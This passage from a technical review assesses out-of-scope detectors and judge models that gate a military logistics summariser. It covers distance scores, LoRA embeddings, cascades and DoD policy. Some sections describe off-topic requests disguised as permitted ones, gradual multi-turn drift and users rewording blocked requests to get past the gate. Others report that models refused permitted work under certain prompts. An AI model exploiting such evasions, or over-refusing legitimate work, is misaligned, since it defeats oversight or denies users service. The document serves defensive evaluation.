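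Chen and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The margin loss lowered the fine-tuned model's miss rate on text from new sources from 81.0% to 51.7%, but raised it slightly on unseen classes, from 33.9% to 37.6%. Contrastive training therefore seems to restore some of the model's ability to detect unfamiliar sources, which fine-tuning had weakened, without making the boundary clearer.

The brigade would also need classes to contrast. Classes such as "fuel" and "ammunition" would not help with the convoy question. To teach the model to separate summaries from targeting questions, the brigade would need examples of targeting questions.

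### Training on outliers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced outlier exposure, which trains a classifier on permitted examples and a separate collection of unfamiliar ones. The classifier learns to predict the correct class for permitted examples and to spread its probability evenly across the classes for unfamiliar ones, so with two classes it should give each 50%. A low top probability then becomes a more reliable sign that an input is unfamiliar.

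Outliers are hard to choose. Sundararaman, Mehta and Carin (2022), in *Pseudo-OOD training for robust language models*, warn that a model can overfit to the chosen collection, much as Yunis and colleagues' models did when fine-tuned to refuse.

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pretrained Transformers*, avoided collecting outliers by damaging permitted text. Their method has five steps:

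1. Train a classifier on the permitted text and measure every example's Mahalanobis distance.
2. Take one example and hide the token that received the most attention from the model.
3. Keep hiding tokens in this order until the example is farther away than every permitted example in its class.
4. Label the damaged text as an extra "outlier" class.
5. Retrain a copy of the model with the margin loss so that the outlier class is separate from the permitted ones. During this training, random words replace the hidden tokens.

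The table compares miss rates at 95% acceptance for ordinary fine-tuning, the margin loss alone, and the margin loss with these synthetic outliers. All three use Mahalanobis distance.

| Permitted text | Unfamiliar text | Ordinary | Margin loss | With synthetic outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | Business reviews | 93.5% | 60.2% | 36.8% |
| Five news categories | Other news categories | 68.7% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
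| Film reviews | Reviews edited to reverse their sentiment | 94.0% | 93.4% | 93.8% |

Synthetic outliers helped a lot when the source changed, slightly with unseen news categories, and hardly at all with the edited reviews. A likely reason is that hiding words can remove a review's verdict but not reverse it. Similarly, replacing "fuel" in a summary request with a random word produces a damaged summary request, not a request for a target.

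Kim and colleagues also varied how many tokens they hid. As the outliers moved farther from the permitted text, detection got worse on every dataset they tested. Recipes would probably therefore be poor outliers for the brigade.

Sundararaman and colleagues kept the keywords that most influenced the classifier and hid much of the surrounding text. They then trained the model for one more pass with a loss that pushed each damaged example away from its original. The results were mixed. On one set of dialogues, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose from 76.9 to 81.1. On another, it rose only from 73.1 to 74.1, and the error rate at their chosen operating point increased from 63.8% to 69.3%.

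For the brigade, targeting questions written about its own reports should make better outliers than either kind of damaged text. Training a good probe requires the same examples, but outlier training would use them to change the model's embeddings.

### Reading the LoRA layers

If a developer has fine-tuned a model with LoRA, a detector can use the small matrices trained on the task. In each layer with LoRA, the matrix *A* reduces the input *x* to a short vector *Ax*, and *B* then expands it. Everything LoRA adds to the layer's output passes through *Ax*, so this vector may keep the information that matters for the task and leave out much of the irrelevant variation in the full activation.

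In *Beyond fine-tuning*, Salimbeni, Craighero and colleagues (2024) tested this on Llama 2 7B. They tuned the model on MedMCQA, about 194,000 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They attached rank-16 LoRA matrices at two places in each of the 32 layers, averaged each *Ax* over the question's tokens, and joined the averages into one embedding. These settings give 32 × 2 × 16 = 1,024 numbers, but they report 2,048.

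The unfamiliar questions came from a general exam benchmark. The table gives the AUROC for several of its subjects.

| Subject | Mahalanobis, last layer | Mahalanobis, LoRA | Relative Mahalanobis, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 0.312 | 0.733 | 0.730 |
| Clinical knowledge | 0.428 | 0.814 | 0.688 |
| College biology | 0.774 | 0.890 | 0.998 |
| Computer science | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
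| Professional law | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.999 |

On the last layer, Mahalanobis distance usually scored anatomy questions as more typical of MedMCQA than MedMCQA's own test questions. The LoRA embeddings corrected this ranking and kept detection of law and computer science nearly perfect. Relative Mahalanobis distance did just as well on anatomy with the ordinary last layer, but it needed a background collection of biomedical questions. Avoiding that requirement was the main benefit of LoRA embeddings on anatomy.

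The comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from LoRA itself, because the LoRA embedding combined all 32 layers while the ordinary one used only the last. Other researchers have improved detection just by combining layers. A fairer test would compare the LoRA embedding with similarly short summaries of the ordinary activations from every layer.

The anatomy test also has a problem. MedMCQA covers 21 medical subjects, and a medical entrance exam would normally include anatomy, so the benchmark's anatomy questions may differ from the permitted ones mainly in source and wording. If so, they are more like the summary in the ally's format than the convoy question, and an assistant for medical exams should accept them.

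The designer has to keep *A* separately to compute LoRA embeddings, because developers often merge *BA* into the original weights to make the model faster. The method doesn't apply directly to models whose developers updated all the weights, such as the military models from FitzGerald and colleagues and from Park and colleagues. LoRA embeddings also shifted much more than last-layer embeddings when Salimbeni and colleagues continued the fine-tuning, so the brigade would have to refit its detector after every model update.

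### LoRA-BAM

Wu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-BAM*, kept the LoRA embeddings but replaced Mahalanobis distance with boxes. They sort the permitted embeddings into clusters and draw a box around each one. For number *j* of the embedding, the box around cluster *i* runs from the cluster's smallest value *l<sub>ij</sub>* to its largest value *u<sub>ij</sub>*, with some extra room on both sides:

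*l<sub>ij</sub>* − Δ*σ<sub>ij</sub>* ≤ *x<sub>j</sub>* ≤ *u<sub>ij</sub>* + Δ*σ<sub>ij</sub>*

Here *σ<sub>ij</sub>* is the standard deviation of that number within the cluster, and Δ controls how far the box extends beyond the cluster's values. If a cluster's values for one number run from 2 to 5 with a standard deviation of 0.8, then Δ = 0.5 extends the range to 1.6–5.4. A request with a value of 5.6 for that number lies outside the box even if all its other numbers are typical. The gate flags a request that lies outside every box.

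Separate boxes can leave the space between fuel and ammunition requests outside the permitted region. They can also be more sensitive than Mahalanobis distance to a large shift in one number. In the earlier calculation with 768 independent directions, Mahalanobis distance caught about 8% of requests that shifted by 3 standard deviations in a single direction. A box that accepts 95% of permitted requests would extend about 4 standard deviations each way and catch about 20%. But if the same total shift were spread over nine directions, at 1 standard deviation each, the box would catch only about 6%.

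Boxes alone did not work well. With ordinary fine-tuning and Δ = 1, they caught fewer unfamiliar questions than Mahalanobis distance did on four of five subjects, and they refused slightly more permitted questions.

Wu and colleagues therefore changed the fine-tuning. They had another language model rephrase each training question *q* as *q*′ and added a loss for the distance between the two LoRA embeddings:

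*L* = *L*<sub>answer</sub> + *λ* ‖*f*(*q*) − *f*(*q*′)‖

*L*<sub>answer</sub> is the usual loss for producing the right answer, and *λ* sets the weight of the added term. If different wordings of a question have similar embeddings, the boxes can be smaller and still accept 95% of permitted questions.

The next table shows the percentage of questions that each detector rejected after this training, with thresholds set to accept 95% of permitted questions.

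| Questions | Boxes | Mahalanobis | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased permitted questions | 3% | 7% | 9% |
| Anatomy | 55% | 25% | 17% |
| Biology | 58% | 49% | 41% |
| Nutrition | 91% | 35% | 26% |
| Law | 95% | 96% | 97% |
| Computer science | 84% | 77% | 81% |

The improvement on nutrition is large, but the boxes still passed 45% of anatomy questions. Each set of unfamiliar questions had only 100 items, so sampling error alone gives the anatomy rejection rate a range of roughly 45% to 65%, and the boxes and Mahalanobis distance differ by only one question on law. Wu and colleagues also used only one small model, with 0.5 billion parameters, and few random seeds. They followed Salimbeni and colleagues' setup, so some of the anatomy questions the boxes rejected may have been ones a medical assistant should answer.

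The paraphrase loss may be the more useful idea for the brigade. A designer could pair each ordinary report with the same information in the ally's format and train the model to give both versions similar embeddings. The designer would need to check the pairs, because a careless rewrite of "list the convoys that arrived late" could change the request, and the model would then learn to treat the two different requests as similar.

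### Uncertainty and wrong answers

Other researchers use LoRA to measure the model's uncertainty. Ordinary training finds one value for each LoRA weight, while a Bayesian version estimates a range of plausible values. If models with different plausible values disagree about an input, the input is probably unfamiliar. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) reports that models with ordinary LoRA are often overconfident, and that some Bayesian versions are better at detecting text from other tasks.

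*Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (2026) measured AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.81 when sentiment analysis was the permitted task and news stories were unfamiliar, and 0.83 to 0.90 when news was the permitted task and film-review sentences were unfamiliar. These results are modest, since distance detectors are often nearly perfect at detecting text from a different task. They also don't cover requests near the boundary.

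A scope score also does little to predict whether an answer is correct. Salimbeni and colleagues used Mahalanobis distance on the LoRA embeddings to predict which questions their model would get wrong. The AUROC was 0.531 on MedMCQA's own questions, 0.523 on the medical and biological subjects from the other benchmark, and 0.509 on distant subjects, all close to guessing. The entropy of the model's answer did slightly better on MedMCQA, at 0.554, and combining the two scores gave 0.589. A request for an ordinary fuel summary could therefore pass the brigade's gate with a very low alarm score and still get the wrong total.

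## Does a second model that reads the request catch what a score misses?

A language model can compare a request with the written rules, while a distance score can only compare it with earlier requests. The brigade could give a second model, the judge, a scope statement such as "summarise the brigade's fuel and ammunition reports, including those from the attached allied battalion, and do nothing else". A judge that applies this correctly passes the summary in the ally's format and blocks the convoy question, the two cases that a distance score gets wrong. When the allied battalion leaves, the brigade can delete a phrase from the statement instead of refitting a detector.

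Judges do catch many near-boundary requests, but their error rates depend heavily on the model and on how its instructions are worded.

### An off-topic classifier from Singapore

Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, built small models that judge whether a request is on-topic and that a developer can train before a chatbot has any users. They had GPT-4o write more than two million pairs of a system prompt and a user request, half on-topic and half off-topic, and used about 17,000 pairs for training and validation.

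Two kinds of classifier were trained. The bi-encoder embeds the system prompt and the request separately, then compares the embeddings in a few added layers. The cross-encoder reads both as one text, so every layer can relate words in the request to words in the system prompt.

The table shows results on 17,201 held-out pairs. Chua and colleagues report precision, the share of flagged requests that were off-topic. The last column gives the false-refusal rate, calculated as the share caught × (1/precision − 1). This assumes the test set is also evenly split between on-topic and off-topic requests.

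| Method | Off-topic requests caught | Approximate false refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Trained cross-encoder | 99% | 1% |
| Trained bi-encoder | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to classify | 99% | 5% |
| Nearest neighbours, six stored examples | 63% | 4% |
| Cosine distance between system prompt and request | 42% | 1% |

The distance methods used either six examples or none, so the table understates what a well-fitted distance detector can do. GPT-4o mini did better on every reported measure as a separate judge than when its system prompt told it to refuse off-topic questions.

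GPT-4o wrote both the training and test pairs. Chua and colleagues report similar results on pairs written by three other models, but those are synthetic too. When they paired harmful requests from other collections with random system prompts, the ranking of the two classifiers reversed. On HarmBench, for example, the cross-encoder caught 83% of the requests and the bi-encoder caught 99%.

The main difficulty for the brigade is that "off-topic" means any request irrelevant to the domain or scope in the system prompt. The convoy question is relevant to logistics reports, so a classifier that has learned relevance may pass it. Training the classifier on the same matched pairs of requests that a probe needs could help. The brigade would also need to check how the classifier shortens long inputs. Chua and colleagues cut their inputs to about 1,000 tokens, which could remove a question placed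 after several pages of reports.

Both classifiers are fast. On an Nvidia T4, a modest data-centre processor, each took about 0.03 seconds per pair.

### Prompted models on neighbouring intents

Sali and Toraman (2025), in *Navigating the Unknown*, tested GPT-4o without fine-tuning on requests much nearer the boundary. They used three public datasets and three from real applications in banking, insurance and telecommunications. In each dataset, they treated half of the intents as permitted and the other half as forbidden.

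In the simplest version, GPT-4o chose from a list naming every permitted intent and a "fallback" option. In another version, a small classifier first picked the most likely permitted intent, then GPT-4o received examples of that intent and confirmed or rejected the choice. Sali and Toraman wrote two prompts for this check, one balanced and one that favored rejection. The table shows the share of forbidden requests that each method caught.

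| Dataset | Small classifier alone | GPT-4o, intent names | GPT-4o check, balanced | GPT-4o check, suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77 | 42.5% | 66.0% | 62.7% | 84.0% |
| CLINC150 | 56.0% | 82.9% | 96.8% | 99.4% |
| DSTC Finance | 78.5% | 92.3% | 95.9% | 98.4% |
| Company data, banking | 81.7% | 84.9% | 84.6% | 94.0% |
| Company data, insurance | 85.6% | 80.7% | 79.8% | 85.6% |
| Company data, telecommunications | 86.3% | 81.2% | 83.4% | 93.0% |

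On BANKING77, the suspicious prompt caught 21 percentage points more than the balanced one, but F1 on permitted requests fell from 93.0 to 89.7 out of 100. F1 is high only if a system finds most cases of a kind and seldom includes other cases with them. The wording therefore acts as a threshold, but an imprecise one, because a designer cannot write a prompt that accepts exactly 95% of permitted requests. If the judge also outputs a probability, as Chua and colleagues' classifiers do, the designer can set a numerical threshold.

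Examples did not always help. On BANKING77, giving GPT-4o ten examples of every permitted intent lowered the share of forbidden requests it caught from 66.0% to 54.9%. Long lists of permitted intents also made the task harder. On CLINC150, the version with examples caught 91.0% with 37 permitted intents and 78.1% with 112. The balanced check, which considers one intent at a time, fell only from 97.9% to 94.9%. The brigade's scope statement covers a single task, so list length should be less of a problem there.

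These results are encouraging compared with Saghir's test on BANKING77, where cosine distance on a very small model barely beat guessing, although he split the intents differently and reported AUROC. Newer models also seem to judge better. Pei Wang and colleagues measured an F1 of 33.8 for GPT-3.5 on forbidden BANKING77 requests in 2024. Sali and Toraman measured 71.6 for GPT-4o with a similar prompt, though on a different split. Models released since then may do better.

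GPT-4o may have seen CLINC150 in training, which could explain part of the success on public datasets. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) also found it hard to collect failures that are truly new to off-the-shelf models, because developers train those models on vast safety datasets. Their benchmark therefore supplies a restricted training set. Sali and Toraman's company data are less likely to have appeared in training, and results on them were lower, though Sali and Toraman attribute the difference mainly to having fewer examples per intent.

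A brigade without a network connection would need a judge it can run locally. Given only intent names, Llama 3.1 70B caught 45.6% of forbidden insurance requests, while GPT-4o caught 79.5%. When the models checked one intent and also received examples of the two next most likely intents, Llama caught 82.3% and GPT-4o caught 90.2%.

### A cascade, and what never reaches the judge

Large judges take time and computing power, which *DROID* (2025) describes as a limit on their use in real time. A cascade reduces both by using a lightweight score to decide the clear cases and sending only uncertain requests to the judge.

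Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, built one around a commercial dialogue system that handles tens of thousands of interactions a day. It works in three steps:

1. DistilBERT, a small text encoder, picks the likeliest permitted intents.
2. A score measures how badly a combination of stored permitted embeddings reconstructs the request's embedding. A large error suggests that the request is unfamiliar or that the first step chose the wrong intent.
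3. If the error exceeds a threshold, Llama 3.1 8B chooses between the three likeliest intents and "out of scope". Otherwise the first choice stands.

Fine-tuning the Llama model with LoRA used only five requests per intent and required no real out-of-scope examples. Each training request appeared twice, once with the candidates from the first step and once with three wrong intents, where the correct answer was "out of scope".

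The table gives F1 for different routing thresholds. The public data come from chatbots for mattresses, fitness supplements and online games.

| Share of requests sent to the judge | Average F1, public data | F1, company data |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.722 | 0.852 |
| Moderate | 0.752 | 0.857 |
| High | 0.761 | 0.853 |
| All | 0.757 | 0.850 |

Sending every request to the judge did not improve accuracy over sending many of them. Fine-tuning mattered more, since the untuned Llama model averaged at most 0.628 on the public data.

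Zaera and colleagues report the share of requests routed to the judge, but no times or prices. If the score takes time *c*<sub>1</sub>, the judge takes *c*<sub>2</sub> and the gate routes a share *r* of requests to the judge, the average delay is *c*<sub>1</sub> + *rc*<sub>2</sub>. With invented values of 10 milliseconds for the score, 500 milliseconds for the judge and a 30% share, the average delay is 160 milliseconds.

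Sending only some requests to the judge limits how many forbidden ones the gate can catch. The first step can choose only permitted intents, so only the judge can catch a forbidden request. If a share *q* of forbidden requests reaches the judge and it recognises a share *d* of those, the cascade catches a share *qd*, which cannot exceed *q* even if the judge is perfect. On the fitness-supplement data, *q* ranged from 70% at the low setting to 96% at the high one. Across the three public datasets, between 70% and 98% of out-of-scope requests reached the judge.

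The judge also made many errors. At the high setting, the cascade caught 74.4% of out-of-scope requests in the fitness data, so the judge recognised about 78% of those it received. Routing accounted for about 4 of the 26 percentage points missed, and the judge for about 22. On the gaming data, a stricter method from *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (2024) caught 95.0% of out-of-scope requests, compared with 74.8% for Zaera and colleagues, but handled only 41.1% of permitted requests correctly, compared with 55.7%.

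Routing could be a much larger problem for the brigade. In the earlier calculation with 768 independent directions, a threshold that flagged 5% of permitted requests flagged only about 8% of targeting questions. If that threshold decided what reaches the judge, even a perfect judge would miss the other 92% or so. The gate would have to route about 41% of permitted requests to send the judge half of the targeting questions, and roughly 85% to send it 90% of them, at which point the cascade would save almost nothing.

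A brigade that handles 200 requests a day has little reason to skip the judge for requests that score as familiar. At two seconds per request, checking all 200 would take less than seven minutes of computing a day. Memory is the tighter limit, unless the brigade fine-tuned its own model with LoRA and can use the base model as the judge. A busier headquarters that needs a cascade could also send the judge a random sample of the requests that score as familiar, to at least estimate how many forbidden ones get through.

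### Requests disguised as permitted ones

A judge that reads every request can still accept an off-topic one that is worded to look permitted. Lei and colleagues measured this in *OffTopicEval* with 20 open-weight models and the 21 jobs described earlier. They had another language model rewrite each off-topic exam question to look like a request within the job while still requiring the same answer.

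For the 12 models in the main comparison, the average failure rate in English was about 30% on the plain questions and 74% on the disguised ones. The paper's introduction gives figures of 12.24% and 70.72%, which come from only three large models. The 70.72% is the fall in their refusal rate, from 87.76% on plain questions to 17.04% on disguised ones, so they failed on about 83% of the disguised questions.

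| Model | Permitted, accepted | Plainly off-topic, refused | Disguised, refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.5% | 56.7% | 35.2% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

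The last four are closed models, available only through their developers' services. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did very well, but further rewriting still led ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer coding questions outside their assigned jobs. All models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones need new measurements. The gpt-oss-20b result matters for military use because FitzGerald and colleagues fine-tuned that model for defence work, though the fine-tuning may have changed how often it refuses.

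These models had to apply the rules and do the job at the same time. A separate judge only has to classify the request, which was easier for GPT-4o mini in the Singapore tests. But Lei and colleagues did not test separate judges on the disguised questions.

Letting a model reason before it answers does not reliably improve its refusal of off-topic questions. Lei and colleagues tested seven Qwen-3 models in English with and without reasoning, and five refused fewer plain off-topic questions with it. The 32-billion-parameter model's refusal rate fell from 96.5% to 37.9%, while the 30-billion-parameter model's rose from 81.9% to 99.5%.

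The disguised questions put a subject from outside the task into a familiar form, whereas the convoy question's subject already belongs to the task. In two-dimensional plots of the embeddings, the disguised questions moved towards the permitted ones but did not fully overlap with them. Such plots distort distances, but they suggest that a distance detector could catch some requests that a reading model answers. A gate could run both and block any request that either flags. If each wrongly refused 5% of permitted requests, together they would wrongly refuse between 5% and 10%.

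For the convoy question, the brigade needs a test in which only the permission changes. *AgentBoundary* (2026) does this for models that use software tools. Its tasks come in matched groups of four, with the same tools and workflow but different facts about whether an action is authorised or forbidden. It checks for both wrongful refusals and forbidden actions. The brigade could similarly submit the same ammunition request twice, first as coming from a staff officer and then from a contractor. The judge would need both the sender's role and the rule about contractors.

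#### Reminding the model of its rules

How a developer writes and places the rules has a large effect on how often a model refuses off-topic questions. When Lei and colleagues gave Llama-3.3 70B only the first of the eight paragraphs in its system prompt, it refused 18% of plain off-topic questions. It refused 85% with six paragraphs and 71% with all eight.

They also tried a method they call P-ground, which adds a short instruction after the user's request telling the model to refer back to its system prompt. The table shows the change in English.

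| Model | Permitted, accepted | Disguised, refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% → 98.3% | 4.2% → 85.4% |
| Qwen-3 30B | 84.6% → 86.2% | 24.0% → 96.8% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% → 98.2% | 63.4% → 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% → 56.6% | 37.3% → 93.8% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 73.7% → 37.1% | 18.2% → 69.3% |

Adding a one-sentence reminder removed most of the failures for Llama and Qwen with almost no downside, but it made Gemini Flash-Lite and Gemma refuse a large share of the work they were supposed to do. With the reminder, Mistral 24B accepted slightly more permitted requests in English, but its acceptance rate fell from 75% to 30% in Chinese and from 67% to 19% in Hindi. A brigade whose ally writes in another language would have to test both languages.

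In another method, Q-ground, the model rewrites the request in its shortest form before responding. Gemini Flash-Lite refused fewer permitted requests with this method, accepting 81.9%, but Llama's refusal rate on disguised questions rose only to 37.1%.

### Reading the start of the answer

A disguised request may become easier to recognise once the model starts to answer it. *PROOD* (Tint, 2025) describes a detector that uses both the request and the answer, but it scores their embeddings and has no judge that reads the rules.

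The designer first names a forbidden category. Llama 3 then writes 200 requests that belong to it and 200 that do not, and answers them all. The detector joins the embedding of each request, *P*, to the embedding of its answer, *R*, and fits one normal distribution to the forbidden pairs and another to the rest. For a new pair *Z* = (*P*, *R*), the score is

Λ(*Z*) = log [*p*<sub>forbidden</sub>(*Z*) / *p*<sub>other</sub>(*Z*)]

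With so few examples, a full covariance matrix gave an F1 of 0. Tint kept only the variance of each number and the covariance between matching numbers in *P* and *R*.

The detector updates its score after each new token of the answer. It blocks the request if the score rises above log(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6, and passes it if the score falls below −4.6. If neither happens within 20 tokens, the request passes.

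The detector had an AUROC of 0.991 on requests that a model without external tools cannot answer. On harmful requests padded with junk text, its AUROC was 0.979, compared with 0.821 for COOD, an earlier method that used only the request. Some of that gain came from the different scoring formula, but the answers seem to have helped more. When Tint applied COOD's formula in his own system, F1 on the padded requests was 0.922, compared with 0.871 for COOD and 0.934 for the full method.

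None of these tests covers requests near the boundary of a job. The brigade would have to name "asks for a target" as a category in advance, and other kinds of forbidden request might pass. The 20-token limit is also a risk for military summaries, which might open with a date, a unit and a standard heading whatever the user asked for. The detector could then reach the limit without a classification and pass the request just before the answer named a convoy.

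### Conversations that leave the scope

Suppose an officer asks for the daily summary, then for the enemy convoys mentioned in the reports, then which one carries the most fuel, and finally "which is most exposed?" Each step is small, and the last message doesn't mention striking a target, so the judge needs the earlier messages to recognise the problem.

But earlier exchanges can make a model more permissive. Lei and colleagues had several models act as a human-resources assistant and opened the conversation with a disguised request that the model was likely to answer. The table shows refusal rates without that opening and immediately after it.

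| Model | Plainly off-topic | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% → 53.0% | 68.9% → 2.8% |
| Phi-4 15B | 87.6% → 58.7% | 66.7% → 8.3% |
| Qwen-3 30B | 99.9% → 80.6% | 94.9% → 69.5% |
| Mistral 24B | 99.9% → 99.3% | 92.9% → 29.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 97.7% → 99.1% | 74.2% → 23.3% |

A single mistake therefore made later ones more likely, especially on disguised requests. The size of the effect may vary a lot, because these figures cover only one job, and Llama's starting rate of 68.9% on disguised questions was far above its average of 4.2% across all 21 jobs.

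Permitted requests can have a similar but milder effect. In a test with a banking assistant, Lei and colleagues placed several ordinary banking questions before an off-topic one. Gemma and Mistral changed about 3% to 6% of their decisions, while Qwen-3 changed none. Disguised questions succeeded more often when more banking questions preceded them, most of all with Gemma.

Both tests switch abruptly between subjects, so they show how earlier turns affect a model but do not measure gradual drift like that in the officer's conversation. A gate that compared each message with the previous one might pass every step of that conversation, so the judge should compare each message with the original scope statement.

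The designer could also have a model rewrite the latest message as a complete question and show the judge only that question and the rules. For example, "Which is most exposed?" would become "Which enemy fuel convoy is most exposed to attack?" The judge then gets the context it needs without the earlier answers that might sway it, but a poor rewrite could drop the forbidden part of the request. To test this, the brigade could write conversations that move from a summary to a target in five or six small steps and record the step at which the gate first blocks each one.

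## What must be settled before a military system relies on the gate?

Whether a headquarters can rely on a gate depends on the gate's error rate, how many forbidden requests arrive, what happens after a block, and what the model can do with a request that gets through. Official rules set some of the conditions, but the people who build and test each system must set most of the numbers.

### What American rules require

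The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human input, and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It does not apply to systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover the brigade's summariser as long as the model only summarises reports.

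A request that gets past the gate could make that distinction less clear. The directive's definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes systems that point out possible targets to operators or prioritise selected targets. If someone had connected the summariser to a weapon system, answering the convoy question would come close to performing those functions, and nobody would have reviewed the model for them.

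Command software is harder to classify. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* finds it unclear where the definitions place AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software behind a strike should itself be treated as a weapon system.

Four of the requirements in the Department of Defense directive would be sensible conditions for a gate even where the directive does not apply:

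- AI must have explicit, well-defined uses, and testing must cover those uses throughout the system's life.
- A weapon must complete an engagement within limits of time, place and other conditions that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator.
- Testing must be realistic and include adversaries who adapt.
- The owner must watch for changes in the system or its surroundings that call for new tests.

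A gate that blocks or escalates is one way to meet the second condition. The directive specifies no maximum miss rate, but it makes a senior official responsible for overseeing the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

The 2023 directive may already be out of date. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, or by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. Two news searches and one web search found no reissued directive, though one may exist. The memorandum also gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI.

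The memorandum's definitions of robustness and controllability imply conflicting requirements for the brigade's gate. Robustness includes maintaining performance outside the intended operating conditions, which the brigade wants when a report arrives in the ally's format. Controllability is the ability to monitor and correct a system, and the brigade needs it when someone asks the convoy question. A gate that blocks everything unfamiliar increases controllability but reduces robustness.

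US Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire, including incidents that begin with a targeting recommendation. The department has said little publicly about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed ten officials, each working on a different Pentagon AI project, about guidelines that the department issued in 2021. According to WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten officials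 cannot represent more than 300 projects. Still, a gate needs monitoring, so a brigade should not assume that someone else has arranged it.

These are American rules. A British headquarters or a NATO staff would have to check its own.

### How many blocks are right

Take a headquarters that sends its model 1,000 requests a day, of which 990 are permitted and 10 are near-boundary. The gate accepts 95% of permitted requests and catches 25% of near-boundary ones, the rate at which Mahalanobis distance rejected anatomy questions in the LoRA-BAM tests. The daily numbers are invented and the catch rate comes from a small civilian model, so the result is an illustration. On an average day, the gate produces

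- 990 × 0.05 = 49.5 false refusals;
- 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 catches;
- 10 × 0.75 = 7.5 misses.

It blocks 52 requests and is right about 2.5 of them, or roughly one in twenty. In general, if *π* is the share of requests that are forbidden, *d* the share of those that the gate catches and *f* the false-refusal rate, then

share of blocks that are right = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

Even a detector that caught all 10 forbidden requests would wrongly refuse 49.5 permitted ones on average, so only about one block in six would be correct. Permitted requests outnumber forbidden ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate on them produces most of the blocks.

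The gate also changes little about what reaches the model. The forbidden share of requests falls from 1% to 0.8%, or 7.5 of the 948 requests that the gate lets through.

The headquarters could raise the threshold to reduce false refusals, but the gate would then catch fewer out-of-scope requests. The next table assumes that the scores of permitted and near-boundary requests follow normal distributions with the same spread, spaced so that the gate catches 25% of near-boundary requests when it accepts 95% of permitted ones.

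| Permitted requests accepted | False refusals a day | Near-boundary requests caught, of 10 | Blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99 | 3.8 | 4% |
| 95% | 50 | 2.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 10 | 0.9 | 8% |
| 99.75% | 2.5 | 0.3 | 12% |

No threshold makes this detector both effective and tolerable to users. At the strictest setting that users would hardly notice, the gate catches one near-boundary request and misses about 29 every three days.

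Requests far outside the mission scope can hide the gate's failure to catch those near the boundary. If 20 of the 990 permitted requests were replaced by requests for recipes, and the gate caught them all, nearly a third of its blocks would be correct. A monthly report would look much better, even though the gate would still miss 7.5 near-boundary requests a day.

### What the alarms do to trust

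Officers who find that 19 of every 20 blocks are mistakes have good reason to expect the next one to be a mistake too. If they can override the gate, doing so every time would be right 95% of the time, but it would also cancel every catch. If reviewers approved 60% of alarms without reading them, the 2.5 daily catches would fall to one.

Frustrated users may abandon the system. Dan Tadross of Scale AI told DefenseScoop how he expected an officer to react when a model answers a planning question by recommending diplomacy: "You slam the laptop closed." His company was selling a product that refuses less, but he is also a Marine Corps reservist who has worked in command centres. An officer who gives up on the approved model may turn to another that has no gate.

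Users can also learn to work around a gate. Suppose the gate had a 25% chance of blocking each new wording of a forbidden request, independent of earlier attempts. A user who tried up to three wordings would get through 98% of the time, though real attempts are not independent. The gate can't treat every retry as suspicious, because many users will be rewording a permitted request that it wrongly refused. But it can group a user's blocked attempts and show them all to the reviewer.

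Operators may also trust the gate too much. A staff officer may take a pass as confirmation that the request was allowed, and check the answer less carefully. A pass from this gate is very weak evidence, since it lowers the chance that a request is forbidden only from 1% to 0.8%. Operator training should include the figures for both blocks and passes. The Department of Defense directive already calls for training that explains the limitations of a weapon's autonomy under realistic conditions.

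### How large a test has to be

Suppose that a tester submits 300 near-boundary requests and the gate catches every one. The true miss rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, and the requests are independent, the chance of no misses in *n* requests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest miss rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

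(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

For *n* = 300, the limit is 1.0%. If the true miss rate were 1%, the gate would have had only a 4.9% chance of recording no misses. The table gives the limit for other results.

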